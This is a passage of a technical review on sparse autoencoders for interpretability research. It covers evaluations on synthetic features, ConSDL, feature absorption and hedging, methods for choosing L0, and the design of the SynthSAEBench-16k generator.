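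A rough calculation gives an idea of the gap in Choi and colleagues' data. For an encoder that has the true directions and keeps the 60 largest dot products, the interference is milder than in Korznikov and colleagues' data, with a standard deviation of

√(60 × 1.13 / 768) ≈ 0.30

If all features were equally frequent, about 15 of the 60 selected features would be inactive with a dictionary of 3,072 features, and about 21 with a dictionary of 12,288. A search can correct many of these mistakes because it accounts for what the other selected features already explain.

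To measure the gap, Choi and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained ReLU and TopK SAEs and replaced the encoder's output with the result of 50 steps of FISTA, a standard algorithm for this minimisation. The next table gives results for equal frequencies. The last two columns show the average correlation between true and recovered coefficients, first with the encoder and then with FISTA.

| Design | Features | MCC for directions | Encoder | Search |
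|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The search helps a lot when the dictionary is good but hardly at all when it is bad, because no search can recover the coefficient of a feature whose direction is missing from the dictionary. With 3,072 features, the search also raises the ReLU SAE's explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89.

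### Does the dictionary or the encoder fail?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the problem to the dictionary, because a search worked with the true directions, even with 10,000 features, but helped little with the directions their SAEs learned. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' results, because most of the SAE dictionaries that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested were poor. The exception was TopK with 100 features, whose directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones.

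Their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may have failed for the simpler reason that the sparsity penalty was too weak, which Conjecture had already found to ruin recovery. With 10 of 100 features active, about 90% of these SAEs' latents were active, so only about a tenth of the active latents matched a feature that was present. That fraction would be about the same if every latent were always active. Choi and colleagues chose the ReLU penalty separately for each dataset, and their ReLU SAEs recovered nearly all the directions in the easiest settings.

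The amount of data also differs greatly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training samples when they varied the number of features. With 10 active features per sample, each feature fires only about ten times when there are 5,000 features, and about five times when there are 10,000. Classical dictionary learning, which did well on 100 features, also fails at this scale, and its coefficient correlation falls to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. But with 100 features it needed 1,000 samples, or about 100 firings per feature. At that rate, 5,000 features would need about 50,000 samples. The failure at scale may therefore be due more to the shortage of data than to the number of features.

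Two other choices make their data harder. An active feature's strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of strengths are below 0.1 and easy to miss. Also, one feature fires only alongside features from one half of the dictionary in training, and only alongside features from the other half in the test. SAEs did worse on the new combinations, but the search with the true dictionary still worked.

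Song and colleagues, in contrast, report successful recovery on synthetic data. Choi and colleagues suggest that the choice of data may explain why recovery succeeds in some studies and fails in others. Their grid makes this plausible, since the same TopK design scores 0.98 in one setting and 0.18 in another. But they didn't run tests on either study's data, so they haven't shown which difference matters most.

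A bad encoder can cause an SAE to learn a bad dictionary. During training, each sample moves a latent's direction towards the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, in proportion to the latent's value. If the encoder activates a latent when its feature is absent, the direction moves towards something unrelated. Replacing the encoder after training doesn't correct these directions, so Choi and colleagues proposed using the search throughout training.

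### Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning

Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each activation in the batch, FISTA searches for a sparse, non-negative code under the current dictionary, using the L1 objective above.
2. The method keeps the latents that FISTA selected and fits their values again without the penalty. If a feature of strength 1 is active alone and λ is 0.3, the penalised search returns 0.7, and refitting brings the value back to 1.
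3. For each active latent, the method finds the most similar latent that is active in the same sample. If their cosine similarity exceeds a margin, it adds a penalty, which discourages duplicates.
4. It holds the codes fixed, updates the directions to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty, and rescales each direction to length 1.

Across the 16 settings, ConSDL's MCC for directions ranges from 0.92 to 1.00 and its coefficient correlation from 0.90 to 1.00. The lowest scores occur in the setting with 12,288 features and α = 1, where the best SAE reached an MCC of only 0.36 for directions. This is strong evidence that the data contain enough information to recover the features and that the SAEs failed because of their design or training.

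ConSDL is less accurate at identifying which features are present. At α = 1, it uses between 103 and 128 latents per sample, although only about 50 features are active, so more than half of its active latents must be false positives. The high coefficient correlation suggests that most of these activate only weakly.

A sparse search during training isn't enough by itself. MP-SAE also builds its codes step by step, and it scored 0.99 with 6,144 equally common features but 0.17 with 9,216. When Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL with parts removed on activations from Pythia-160M, the version with only the sparse search left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead. Refitting revived all of them but left 3,191 duplicates, which the similarity penalty removed. Plain sparse dictionary learning may have failed at scale for Barin-Pacela and colleagues partly because it lacked these additions, so the shortage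 of data isn't the only possible explanation.

Because of the search, ConSDL with 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M takes about 10 times as long per token as TopK to train and about 22 times as long to run.

### What theory predicts

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICLR 2026, concludes from a closed-form solution that SAEs need extremely sparse features. In that solution, recovery becomes complete as the probability that any given feature is zero approaches 1. When features are less sparse, overlapping features shrink in the SAE's output, sometimes enough to change which one looks strongest, and some vanish. The paper proposes reducing this interference by giving dimensions that mix several features less weight in the reconstruction loss.

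In this limit, each feature becomes extremely rare while the number of features stays fixed, so samples with two active features almost disappear. Choi and colleagues' data is far from this limit, with 50 to 60 active features per sample. TopK still scored 0.98 with 3,072 features, so SAEs can come close to full recovery well outside the range where the theory guarantees it.

The grid also shows that the sparsity of individual features is a poor predictor of difficulty. With equal frequencies, each feature is zero in 98.0% of samples when there are 3,072 features and in 99.5% when there are 12,288. The larger dictionary is closer to the theoretical limit by this measure, but TopK recovers it much less well because it has four times as many directions to learn, while the number of active features stays at 60.

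### Agreement between training runs

When the true features are unknown, researchers can still train an SAE several times and compare the results. Song and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency across runs. They measure it with PW-MCC, which compares the dictionaries from two runs, and TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on language-model activations. They also found that latents that match closely across runs tend to get similar explanations, and their synthetic experiments supported using agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery of the true features.

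A simple calculation shows why this might work. Suppose each run learns a direction that has a cosine similarity of c with the true one, and the errors in different runs point in unrelated directions. The directions learned in two runs then have a similarity of about c². For Choi and colleagues' TopK SAEs with 6,144 equally common features, the MCC with the true directions is 0.81, which predicts an agreement of 0.66, close to the measured 0.67. If the same assumptions held for Song and colleagues' SAEs, an agreement of 0.80 would imply a recovery of about 0.89.

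Across all methods and settings, Choi and colleagues found that agreement correlated with recovery at r = 0.90 for dictionaries and r = 0.99 for coefficients. Part of this correlation comes from mixing easy and hard datasets, since an easy dataset raises both scores for most methods. But someone choosing between methods for one language model needs agreement to rank the methods correctly on the same data.

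Dictionaries from different runs sometimes agree well even when recovery is poor. With 12,288 features and α = 1, MP-SAE ranks second of the seven methods in dictionary agreement, at 0.60, but sixth in recovery, at 0.19. At α = 0.7 and 1, its agreement is between 0.52 and 0.64 at every dictionary size, while its recovery is between 0.18 and 0.25. The runs must have learned many of the same wrong directions. The problem is visible in coefficient agreement, which is at most 0.12 for MP-SAE in these settings.

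Choi and colleagues also compared the methods on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Averaged over three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels for each model, ConSDL's agreement was 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for coefficients. MP-SAE's agreement was similar for dictionaries, at 0.82, but only 0.49 for coefficients. When MP-SAE failed on synthetic data, its dictionary agreement was also high and its coefficient agreement lower, so the 0.82 is weak evidence that it found the right directions.

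ConSDL's lead over the SAEs also varied widely between models. Its coefficient agreement on CLIP was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best SAE, but on Pythia-160M it was 0.77, and an ordinary ReLU SAE reached 0.76. ConSDL also did no better overall than the SAEs on language tasks that involved predicting a concept from one or five latents. By contrast, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' classical method beat TopK by an average of 1.2 percentage points on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, although their classifiers could use the whole code.

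The comparison between ReLU and TopK SAEs hints at which synthetic setting resembles a language model. In the grid, ReLU SAEs have higher coefficient agreement than TopK SAEs at α = 0 and 0.5, and lower agreement at 0.7 and 1. ReLU also had higher agreement on Pythia-160M (0.76 against 0.69), as in the settings with smaller exponents. This fits poorly with the exponent of about 1 that Ayonrinde measured for GPT-2 Small latents. But the ReLU SAEs may have been badly trained on the steep synthetic data, so it is premature to infer an exponent from this comparison.

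Even the 0.99 correlation for coefficients comes only from data with independent features. As with Conjecture's comparison of dictionaries, different runs could learn the same merged latent for two features that always fire together. If the two features' strengths were proportional, the latent's coefficients would also match across runs. High agreement between runs on a real model can therefore show that a result is reproducible, but it can't rule out merged features.

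## Small datasets that isolate correlation and hierarchy

Choi et al. and Korznikov et al. used features that fire independently, so their results can't show what happens when features are correlated. Researchers have studied correlation mainly with much smaller datasets, some with only two features, where they can compare every latent with every true feature. In most of these datasets the feature directions are perpendicular, so overlap between directions can't explain an SAE's mistakes.

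### Composed features

Suppose features come in two sets, such as colours and shapes, and every sample contains one of each. An SAE could represent a red triangle with two latents, "red" and "triangle", or with a single "red triangle" latent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the combined latent as feature composition. Training for sparsity favours combined latents because only one is active per sample instead of two.

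A 2024 experiment tested the smallest version, with features x₁ and x₂ in one set, y₁ and y₂ in the other, and one feature from each set active at a time. A small network compressed the four features into a plane, with x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of one axis and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of the other. At first, the two active features always had the same strength A, so every activation lay on a diagonal, at (±A, ±A). SAEs with an L1 penalty mostly learned directions off the axes, towards the composed pairs, because these directions reduce the penalty. Reconstructing (A, A) with latents along the axes takes two activations of A, which total 2A, while a single latent along the diagonal needs only about 1.41A.

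Readers objected that these SAEs had made no mistake, because a single one of the four pairs fully describes each activation, and nothing in the activations indicates that they were built from x and y features. One of the experimenters agreed that the true features of this dataset were not the intended ones.

The objection is weaker for a second version, in which the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The activations then fill a square evenly. Positions along the two axes are independent of each other, unlike positions along the two diagonals, so the data still contain some evidence of the original features. But an L1 penalty depends on the sum of the latent values, not on whether they are independent. Over the square, that sum averages 1 for the axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, and the SAEs learned the diagonals almost every time.

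In a third version, 75% of the samples contained only one feature. Assuming the network stored the features in the same way, the average total is 0.63 for the axes, which are the true features, and 0.77 for the diagonals. By the same calculation, the true features have the lower total once about 22% of samples contain a single feature. The SAEs found the true features more often in this version, but not reliably, so some of the failures must come from training rather than from the loss. Any correlated dataset needs this kind of check, because an SAE can't be expected to find the chosen features if another set describes the data better.

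### Absorption: a parent that disappears into its child

A hierarchy gives an SAE a different way to use fewer active latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1. Feature f₀ fired in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE on 100 million activations, using four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

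They then changed one rule so that feature f₁ fired only when f₀ also fired, making f₀ the parent and f₁ its child. Feature f₁ still fired in 5% of samples. The latent for f₀ no longer fired when f₁ was present. The latent for f₁ now had the decoder direction f₀ + f₁, so it supplied both features' directions. The two independent features were unaffected.

Counting active latents shows what the SAE gains:

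| Features present | Samples per 10,000 | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 500 | 2 | 1 |
| Total firings | | 3,000 | 2,500 |

Both solutions reconstruct every sample perfectly, so any pressure towards sparsity favours absorption. Absorption depends on the hierarchy. If f₁ sometimes fired alone, a latent pointing along f₀ + f₁ would add an unwanted f₀, and no latent could subtract it because latent values can't be negative.

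Chanin and colleagues also proved that the SAE can move towards absorption gradually. Let δ run from 0 for the true dictionary to 1 for full absorption. The parent's encoder reads f₀ − δf₁, and the child's decoder writes f₁ + δf₀. When both features fire, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₀ + (f₁ + δf₀) = f₀ + f₁

This is exact for every δ, while the latent values add up to 2 − δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty. In the proof, the child's decoder vector grows longer as δ increases, which isn't possible in many SAEs. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout as δ goes from 0 to 1, but more slowly, from 2 to 1.41.

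Absorption barely lowers the usual direction scores. The child's latent has a cosine of 0.71 with f₁ and the other three latents match their features perfectly, so MCC is 0.93. But the parent latent is active for only 2,000 of the parent's 2,500 firings, a recall of 0.8, and recall would fall further with each additional child that absorbed the parent.

Absorption also occurs in less regular data. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent fired only weakly alongside the child's, at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and didn't fire at a parent strength of 0.75. The weak firing makes up for a single latent's inability to adjust two strengths separately. When the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when the child was present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone.

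The same pattern appears in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and removing that component eliminated the latent's large effect on how the model spells the word. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. The toy data show that hierarchy is enough to cause absorption. The "short" case matches the predicted pattern, but nobody can check whether "starts with S" and "short" are the model's true features.

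### Trees of features and Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues extended this design to a tree. Their dataset has 20 on-off features in 20 dimensions, with an average of 1.23 active per sample. Each feature can fire only if its parent does, with a set probability for each link. They trained an ordinary ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents were inactive when their children fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, they stayed active, and the learned directions nearly matched the true ones, with only small traces of other features.

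The nested losses explain the difference. Suppose the parent's latent forms the innermost group by itself. When parent and child both fire, that group has a squared error of 1 if the latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption still gives the full dictionary a lower loss, but it now makes the inner group's reconstruction worse.

This comparison may make the Matryoshka SAE look better than it is. Bussmann and colleagues adjusted its sparsity penalty during training to reach the true L0 of 1.2338, and they list that control only for the Matryoshka version. Someone training an SAE on a language model doesn't know the true L0.

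*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) built on the same code to test MP-SAE. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), when features were also correlated within and between levels of the hierarchy, MP-SAE learned the structure faithfully, but BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs couldn't fully reconstruct the data. In Choi and colleagues' larger datasets, which have no hierarchy, MP-SAE did very badly under steep power laws. Success on a small tree therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on thousands of features with uneven frequencies.

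### When the children disappear instead

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which several children collapse into one latent for their parent. In their data, each child has the direction

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where v is the parent direction that all the children share, rᵢ is the part specific to one child, and α sets its size. The specific parts are perpendicular to v and to each other. The children fire independently, and the parent never appears without one of them.

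When k children are active, an SAE can use one latent for each. The reconstruction is then perfect, and at a price of λ per active latent it costs λk. Or it can use a single latent along v, which costs λ plus an error of α²k for the missing specific parts. The two costs are equal at

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.31 for five. The shared latent becomes more favorable as more children are active because it replaces more latents.

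Zhang and colleagues checked the threshold on 30 combinations of family size and α and found it was off by at most 5.3%. That check compares the two codes on random samples without training an SAE, so it mainly confirms the algebra. They also trained TopK SAEs on a four-by-four grid of settings, and 12 of the 16 switched within one active latent of the predicted point. The four misses all had families of 16 children, and they were apparently the only settings with families of that size. Those SAEs kept the parent latent and added latents for the specific parts, a mixed solution that the threshold doesn't account for.

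They also looked at word families in SAEs for Pythia-160m. On held-out families, the parent–child structure of the decoder followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. But these SAEs have a fixed number of active latents and no sparsity penalty λ, and the comparison didn't fully control for word frequency. The results support the predicted ordering but don't test the threshold.

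### A phase diagram with neither recovery nor merging

The absorption datasets have few features and more than enough dimensions to represent them. A 2026 research agenda listed the case of 256 features in 64 dimensions as an open problem and specified an experiment to study it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports part of that experiment, which was meant to map where an SAE recovers the true features and where it merges parent features with their children.

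The generator divides the 256 features into 128 pairs and makes a fraction γ of the pairs hierarchical. An ordinary feature fires with probability 1/32. A child in a hierarchical pair fires only if both its own random draw and its parent's succeed, which happens with probability 1/1,024. Feature strengths lie between 1 and 2. The full grid of 165 settings combines 11 values of γ, five L1 penalties and three dictionary sizes (128, 256 and 512 latents).

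Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs on ten of these settings exactly as specified, then 3,300 more on the whole grid with a faster, more conventional training method. None of the 3,500 recovered all the features at a cosine of 0.95, and none contained a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair. In the ten settings, reconstruction was almost perfect, but a typical feature's best match had a cosine of 0.47 to 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. The share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

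Doubling the training at the best-aligned setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, so stopping too early doesn't fully explain the poor match with the features. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents helped more, but even the best setting in the grid matched only 4.6% of the features.

Hierarchy can't be the main cause, because the SAEs failed just as badly at γ = 0, where features fire independently. Crowding is a more likely cause. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments fitted a threshold of 2k·ln(m/k) dimensions, which is about 55 with eight of 256 features active, or 87% of the 64 available. In Choi and colleagues' hardest equal-frequency setting, which is about as crowded at 83%, their ReLU SAE reached an MCC of only 0.37.

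The penalties may also have been too weak for an encoder that works in one pass. Even the strongest, 0.01, adds only about 8 × 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.12 per sample to the loss of the true code. If the encoder takes dot products with the true directions, interference among the eight active features alone produces a reconstruction loss of about 1. A dense code that reconstructs almost perfectly can easily have a lower total loss. But a stronger penalty might not fix this, since the alignment peaked at 0.003 and was worse at 0.01.

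The absence of merges is therefore weak evidence that hierarchy is harmless. For two features and an exact search, theory predicts one latent along the parent and one along the sum of parent and child, which is what Chanin and colleagues' SAE learned. Plascencia's SAEs hardly aligned with single features, so they had little to merge. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of γ, because making a pair hierarchical makes the child 32 times rarer. Plascencia acknowledges this and proposes a control that keeps the frequencies the same.

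### Feature hedging: one latent for two features

Absorption requires an SAE with enough latents for both features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when an SAE has too few latents. Their smallest dataset has two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, both with strength 1. They trained an SAE with a single latent on it. Feature f₁ fires in 25% of samples. The ideal latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

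Suppose the latent switches on exactly when f₁ is present. The SAE then has only two possible outputs, the decoder bias b when f₁ is absent and b + d when it is present, where d is the latent's contribution. The squared error is smallest when each output equals the average activation in its group:

b = P(f₂ | no f₁) · f₂

b + d = f₁ + P(f₂ | f₁) · f₂

Subtracting one from the other gives the latent's direction:

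d = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁)] · f₂

The bracket is zero if the features are independent, positive if they tend to fire together, and negative if they tend to avoid each other. For the four firing rules that Chanin and colleagues used, the formula gives:

| Firing rule | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Latent direction | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ | 0.2 f₂ |
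| f₂ is a child of f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ + 0.2 f₂ | 0 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ + 0.1 f₂ | 0.1 f₂ |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ − 0.1 f₂ | 0.2 f₂ |

The trained SAEs tilted in these directions. With independent features, the latent matched f₁ and the bias contained f₂ with a size of 0.2, as predicted. With a child feature, the f₂ component was about a quarter of the f₁ component, slightly more than the formula gives. The reason is that the encoder tilts too, which makes the latent's value larger when both features are present. If encoder and decoder share the same weights and there is no bias, the best angle θ between the latent and f₁ satisfies

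tan 2θ = 2P(both) / P(f₁ alone) = 2 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.5

The f₂ component is then tan θ ≈ 0.24 times the f₁ component, which agrees with the trained SAE.

The reconstruction loss causes the tilt, so a stronger sparsity penalty often doesn't help. A child never fires without its parent, so adding some of f₂ to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire more often. Neither does a negative f₂ component. With positive correlation, a tilted encoder can also fire on f₂ alone, and Chanin and colleagues report that a strong L1 penalty removed the hedging. The formula suggests that the decoder should still keep a small tilt, because tilting it doesn't add firings, so the correction may be only approximate.

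With two latents, the SAE recovered both correlated features perfectly, even with a weak penalty. However, the correlations in this control are weak, with phi coefficients of about 0.13 and −0.11. Two features that always fire together would still merge in an SAE with enough latents.

Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but creates more opportunity for absorption. Hedging changes the direction of both a latent's encoder and its decoder, while absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder and leaves the parent's decoder unchanged.

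Matryoshka SAEs have both problems, because their inner groups are in effect very narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues tested this with one parent feature and three child features, each firing in 15% of the samples that contained the parent. The inner group had one latent, and its loss had an adjustable weight. A high weight caused hedging and a low one caused absorption. At a weight of 0.25 the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect. However, they had initialized the SAE at the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this solution is nearly stable, not that training would find it. When the three children had different firing probabilities, no single weight worked for all of them.

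To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy that had no new latents for comparison. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents took over, the old latents' decoder directions should shift as they lose those parts. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the shift was much larger in narrow SAEs but was above zero at every width. For example, a new latent for style sheets in HTML drew most strongly on an old latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use when linking to style sheets.

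The dependence on width is good evidence for hedging. The failure to reach zero is weaker evidence, because the baseline measures shifts towards random directions. Learned latents point towards the directions in which activations vary most, and so, probably, do ordinary differences between two training runs.

### An L0 that is too low

Hedging can also occur in an SAE with enough latents if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, began with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fires in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2, and f₀ is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of f₀, but no component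 of one another. When f₀ was negatively correlated with the other features, the f₀ component was negative.

The mechanism resembles the one-latent case. When the limit prevents the latent for f₀ from firing, the other active latents carry information about whether f₀ is present, so mixing some of f₀ into their directions lowers the average error.

A larger dataset has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing probabilities that fall linearly from 0.345 to 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give its true L0 as 11. The probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the step that correlates the features may raise them slightly. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

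Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with a correct SAE, which had the same L0 and the true feature directions in its encoder and decoder. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the correct SAE had 4.88. Part of the gap arises because they fixed the correct SAE's bias at zero. If the L0 limit is equally likely to drop any firing, the best bias would lower the correct SAE's error by about 0.6 to 0.7. That is roughly a third of the 2.15 gap, so most of the trained SAE's advantage must come from its mixed latents.

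This undermines a standard way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer the design that reconstructs best at each L0. Below the true L0, a method that returned exactly the right dictionary would score worse than one that mixed correlated features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, though their latents barely resembled the true features.

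### Finding the right L0 without the true features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proposed test starts from the idea that a latent for one feature should have almost no overlap with an activation that doesn't contain it. A latent that mixes many features will overlap with many activations. The test has four steps:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from each activation in a batch of b samples.
2. Take the dot product of each result with every decoder direction.
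3. Sort all these values from largest to smallest.
4. Read off the value at position n·b, where n is well above any plausible L0, up to about half the number of latents.

The estimate is the L0 with the lowest score. On the dataset with 50 features, this was 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18. The average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was also lowest at that L0.

These data are an easy test for both scores because the true directions are perpendicular. The correct dictionary has pairwise cosines of zero, which no dictionary can improve on. In superposition, the true directions overlap, so a wrong dictionary might be spread out more evenly than the correct one. Plascencia's SAEs would be a good test of the scores because they reconstruct the data almost perfectly even though their latents are poorly aligned.

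The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. JumpReLU SAEs needed less careful tuning, since a wide range of sparsity penalties led to an L0 close to the true one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on language models at many values of L0. On Llama 3.2 1B, the score had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it was nearly flat over a long range of L0 but rose sharply when L0 was too low. In both models, the score began to rise as L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents were also best at predicting concepts at about that L0, across more than 100 tasks. Many openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso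 conclude that most are too sparse.

The agreement with the prediction tasks is the strongest evidence here, because those tasks don't depend on the decoder score. But the best L0 seems to vary between features. At an L0 of 750, the dot products suggested that some latents had become cleaner while others mixed more features. When Chanin and colleagues looked for single latents that detect a token's first letter in Gemma Scope, the best SAEs had an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. These values are well below 200, though they aren't strictly comparable because those SAEs have a different design.

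## How SynthSAEBench-16k is generated

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combined many features, superposition, long-tailed feature frequencies, correlation and hierarchy in SynthSAEBench-16k. Most toy datasets with correlation or hierarchy have few features and no superposition, while the larger datasets with superposition and long tails have features that fire independently. They included correlation and hierarchy because these cause hedging and absorption in small datasets.

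The benchmark is a fixed generator, not a stored set of activations. Anyone can download it and draw as many samples as they like from the same features, so results from different SAE designs are comparable. These are its settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 |
| Target firing probabilities | Zipfian with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Average L0 | about 34 |
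| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four children per parent, three levels below the root |
| Siblings | mutually exclusive throughout |
| Correlation | rank 25, scale 0.1 |
| Mean strength | from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Standard deviation of strength | absolute value of a normal draw with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, one per feature |
| Directions | random, then 100 orthogonalisation steps with learning rate 0.0003 |
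| Bias | norm 10 |

A full tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the trees contain 10,880 features (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give 10,884). The other 5,504 or so have no parent or children.

### The algorithm

The generator first fixes everything that stays the same from one sample to the next:

1. Draw each direction fᵢ at random from the unit sphere. Reduce the overlaps between directions by gradient descent, then rescale each direction to length 1.
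2. Give each feature a target firing probability pᵢ, a mean strength μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and arrange the trees.
3. Convert each pᵢ into a sampling probability qᵢ. The two are equal for features without a parent, but qᵢ is higher for child features, because later steps will switch many of them off. Compute the threshold τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − qᵢ), which a standard normal draw exceeds with probability qᵢ.

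It then builds each sample as follows:

4. Draw 16,384 correlated normal numbers gᵢ, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Switch feature i on if gᵢ > τᵢ.
6. Give each active feature the strength cᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ), where εᵢ is a fresh standard normal draw. This is the rectified Gaussian.
7. Work down the trees from the roots. At each level, switch off every child whose parent is off. If several siblings are still on, keep one at random. Multiply its strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength.
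8. Add everything up: x = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ + b, where b is the bias.

Steps 4 and 5 implement the Gaussian copula. Each gᵢ has variance 1 whatever its correlation with the others, so feature i passes its threshold with probability exactly qᵢ. A researcher can therefore change the correlations without changing how often each feature passes its threshold. The correlated draw determines whether a feature fires, without the independent coin toss that removed nearly all the correlation from Conjecture's dataset.

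The rectification in step 6 rarely matters. The average σᵢ is about 0.6 and the means are at least 4, so a typical feature would need a draw about seven standard deviations below its mean to go negative.

The Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build code sets a bias parameter of 0.5. If this put 0.5 in each of the bias vector's 768 entries, the vector's norm would be 13.9 instead of 10. The safest way to reproduce the bias when rebuilding the generator is to copy the vector from the released model.

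### A power law shifted downwards

The stated frequencies can't come from a pure power law. With an exponent of 0.5 and a top probability of 0.4, the last feature would fire with probability 0.4/√16,384 ≈ 0.0031, six times the stated minimum, and the probabilities would add up to about 102.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that they scale the curve to lie between the two limits. The simplest way to do that is to stretch it and shift it down until both ends fit:

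pᵢ = 0.4026/√i − 0.0026

This gives 0.4 at rank 1 and 0.0005 at rank 16,384, and the probabilities add up to about 59.

The shift hardly affects the common features but makes the tail much steeper. The frequencies of the most common features fall like a power law with exponent 0.5, but the local exponent rises to 0.86 by rank 4,096 and 3.1 at the last rank. An exponent of 0.5 therefore describes only the first few hundred features well. The rarest latents in Ayonrinde's measurements were also rarer than a power law would predict, perhaps because of training.

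Ayonrinde fitted an exponent of about 1, twice the benchmark's. With 16,384 features and a top probability of 0.4, a pure power law with exponent 1 would give an L0 of only about 4. A steeper curve would therefore need many more features or a higher top probability to reach a realistic L0.

The benchmark is closer to the measurements for frequent features. The most common feature fires in 40% of samples, like the densest latents in GPT-2 Small, and 15 features fire in more than 10%. Unlike many of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied, these 15 features don't come in opposite pairs.

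### Corrections for child features

Without a correction, child features would fire far less often than their targets. For example, the root at rank 16 fires in 9.8% of samples. If each of its four children had a target of 2.65% and passed its own threshold that often, but could fire only when the root was on, it would fire in only about 0.26% of samples, and exclusion would remove some of those firings.

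Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiply the target by two factors. The hierarchy factor is one over the parent's target probability, here 1/0.098 ≈ 10.2. It converts the child's target into a probability of 0.27 given that the parent is on. The same formula works at every depth because the parent's probability has already been corrected, so the child's needs correcting only for its immediate parent.

The exclusion factor makes up for contests that the child loses to its siblings:

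1 + Σ pⱼ/p_parent

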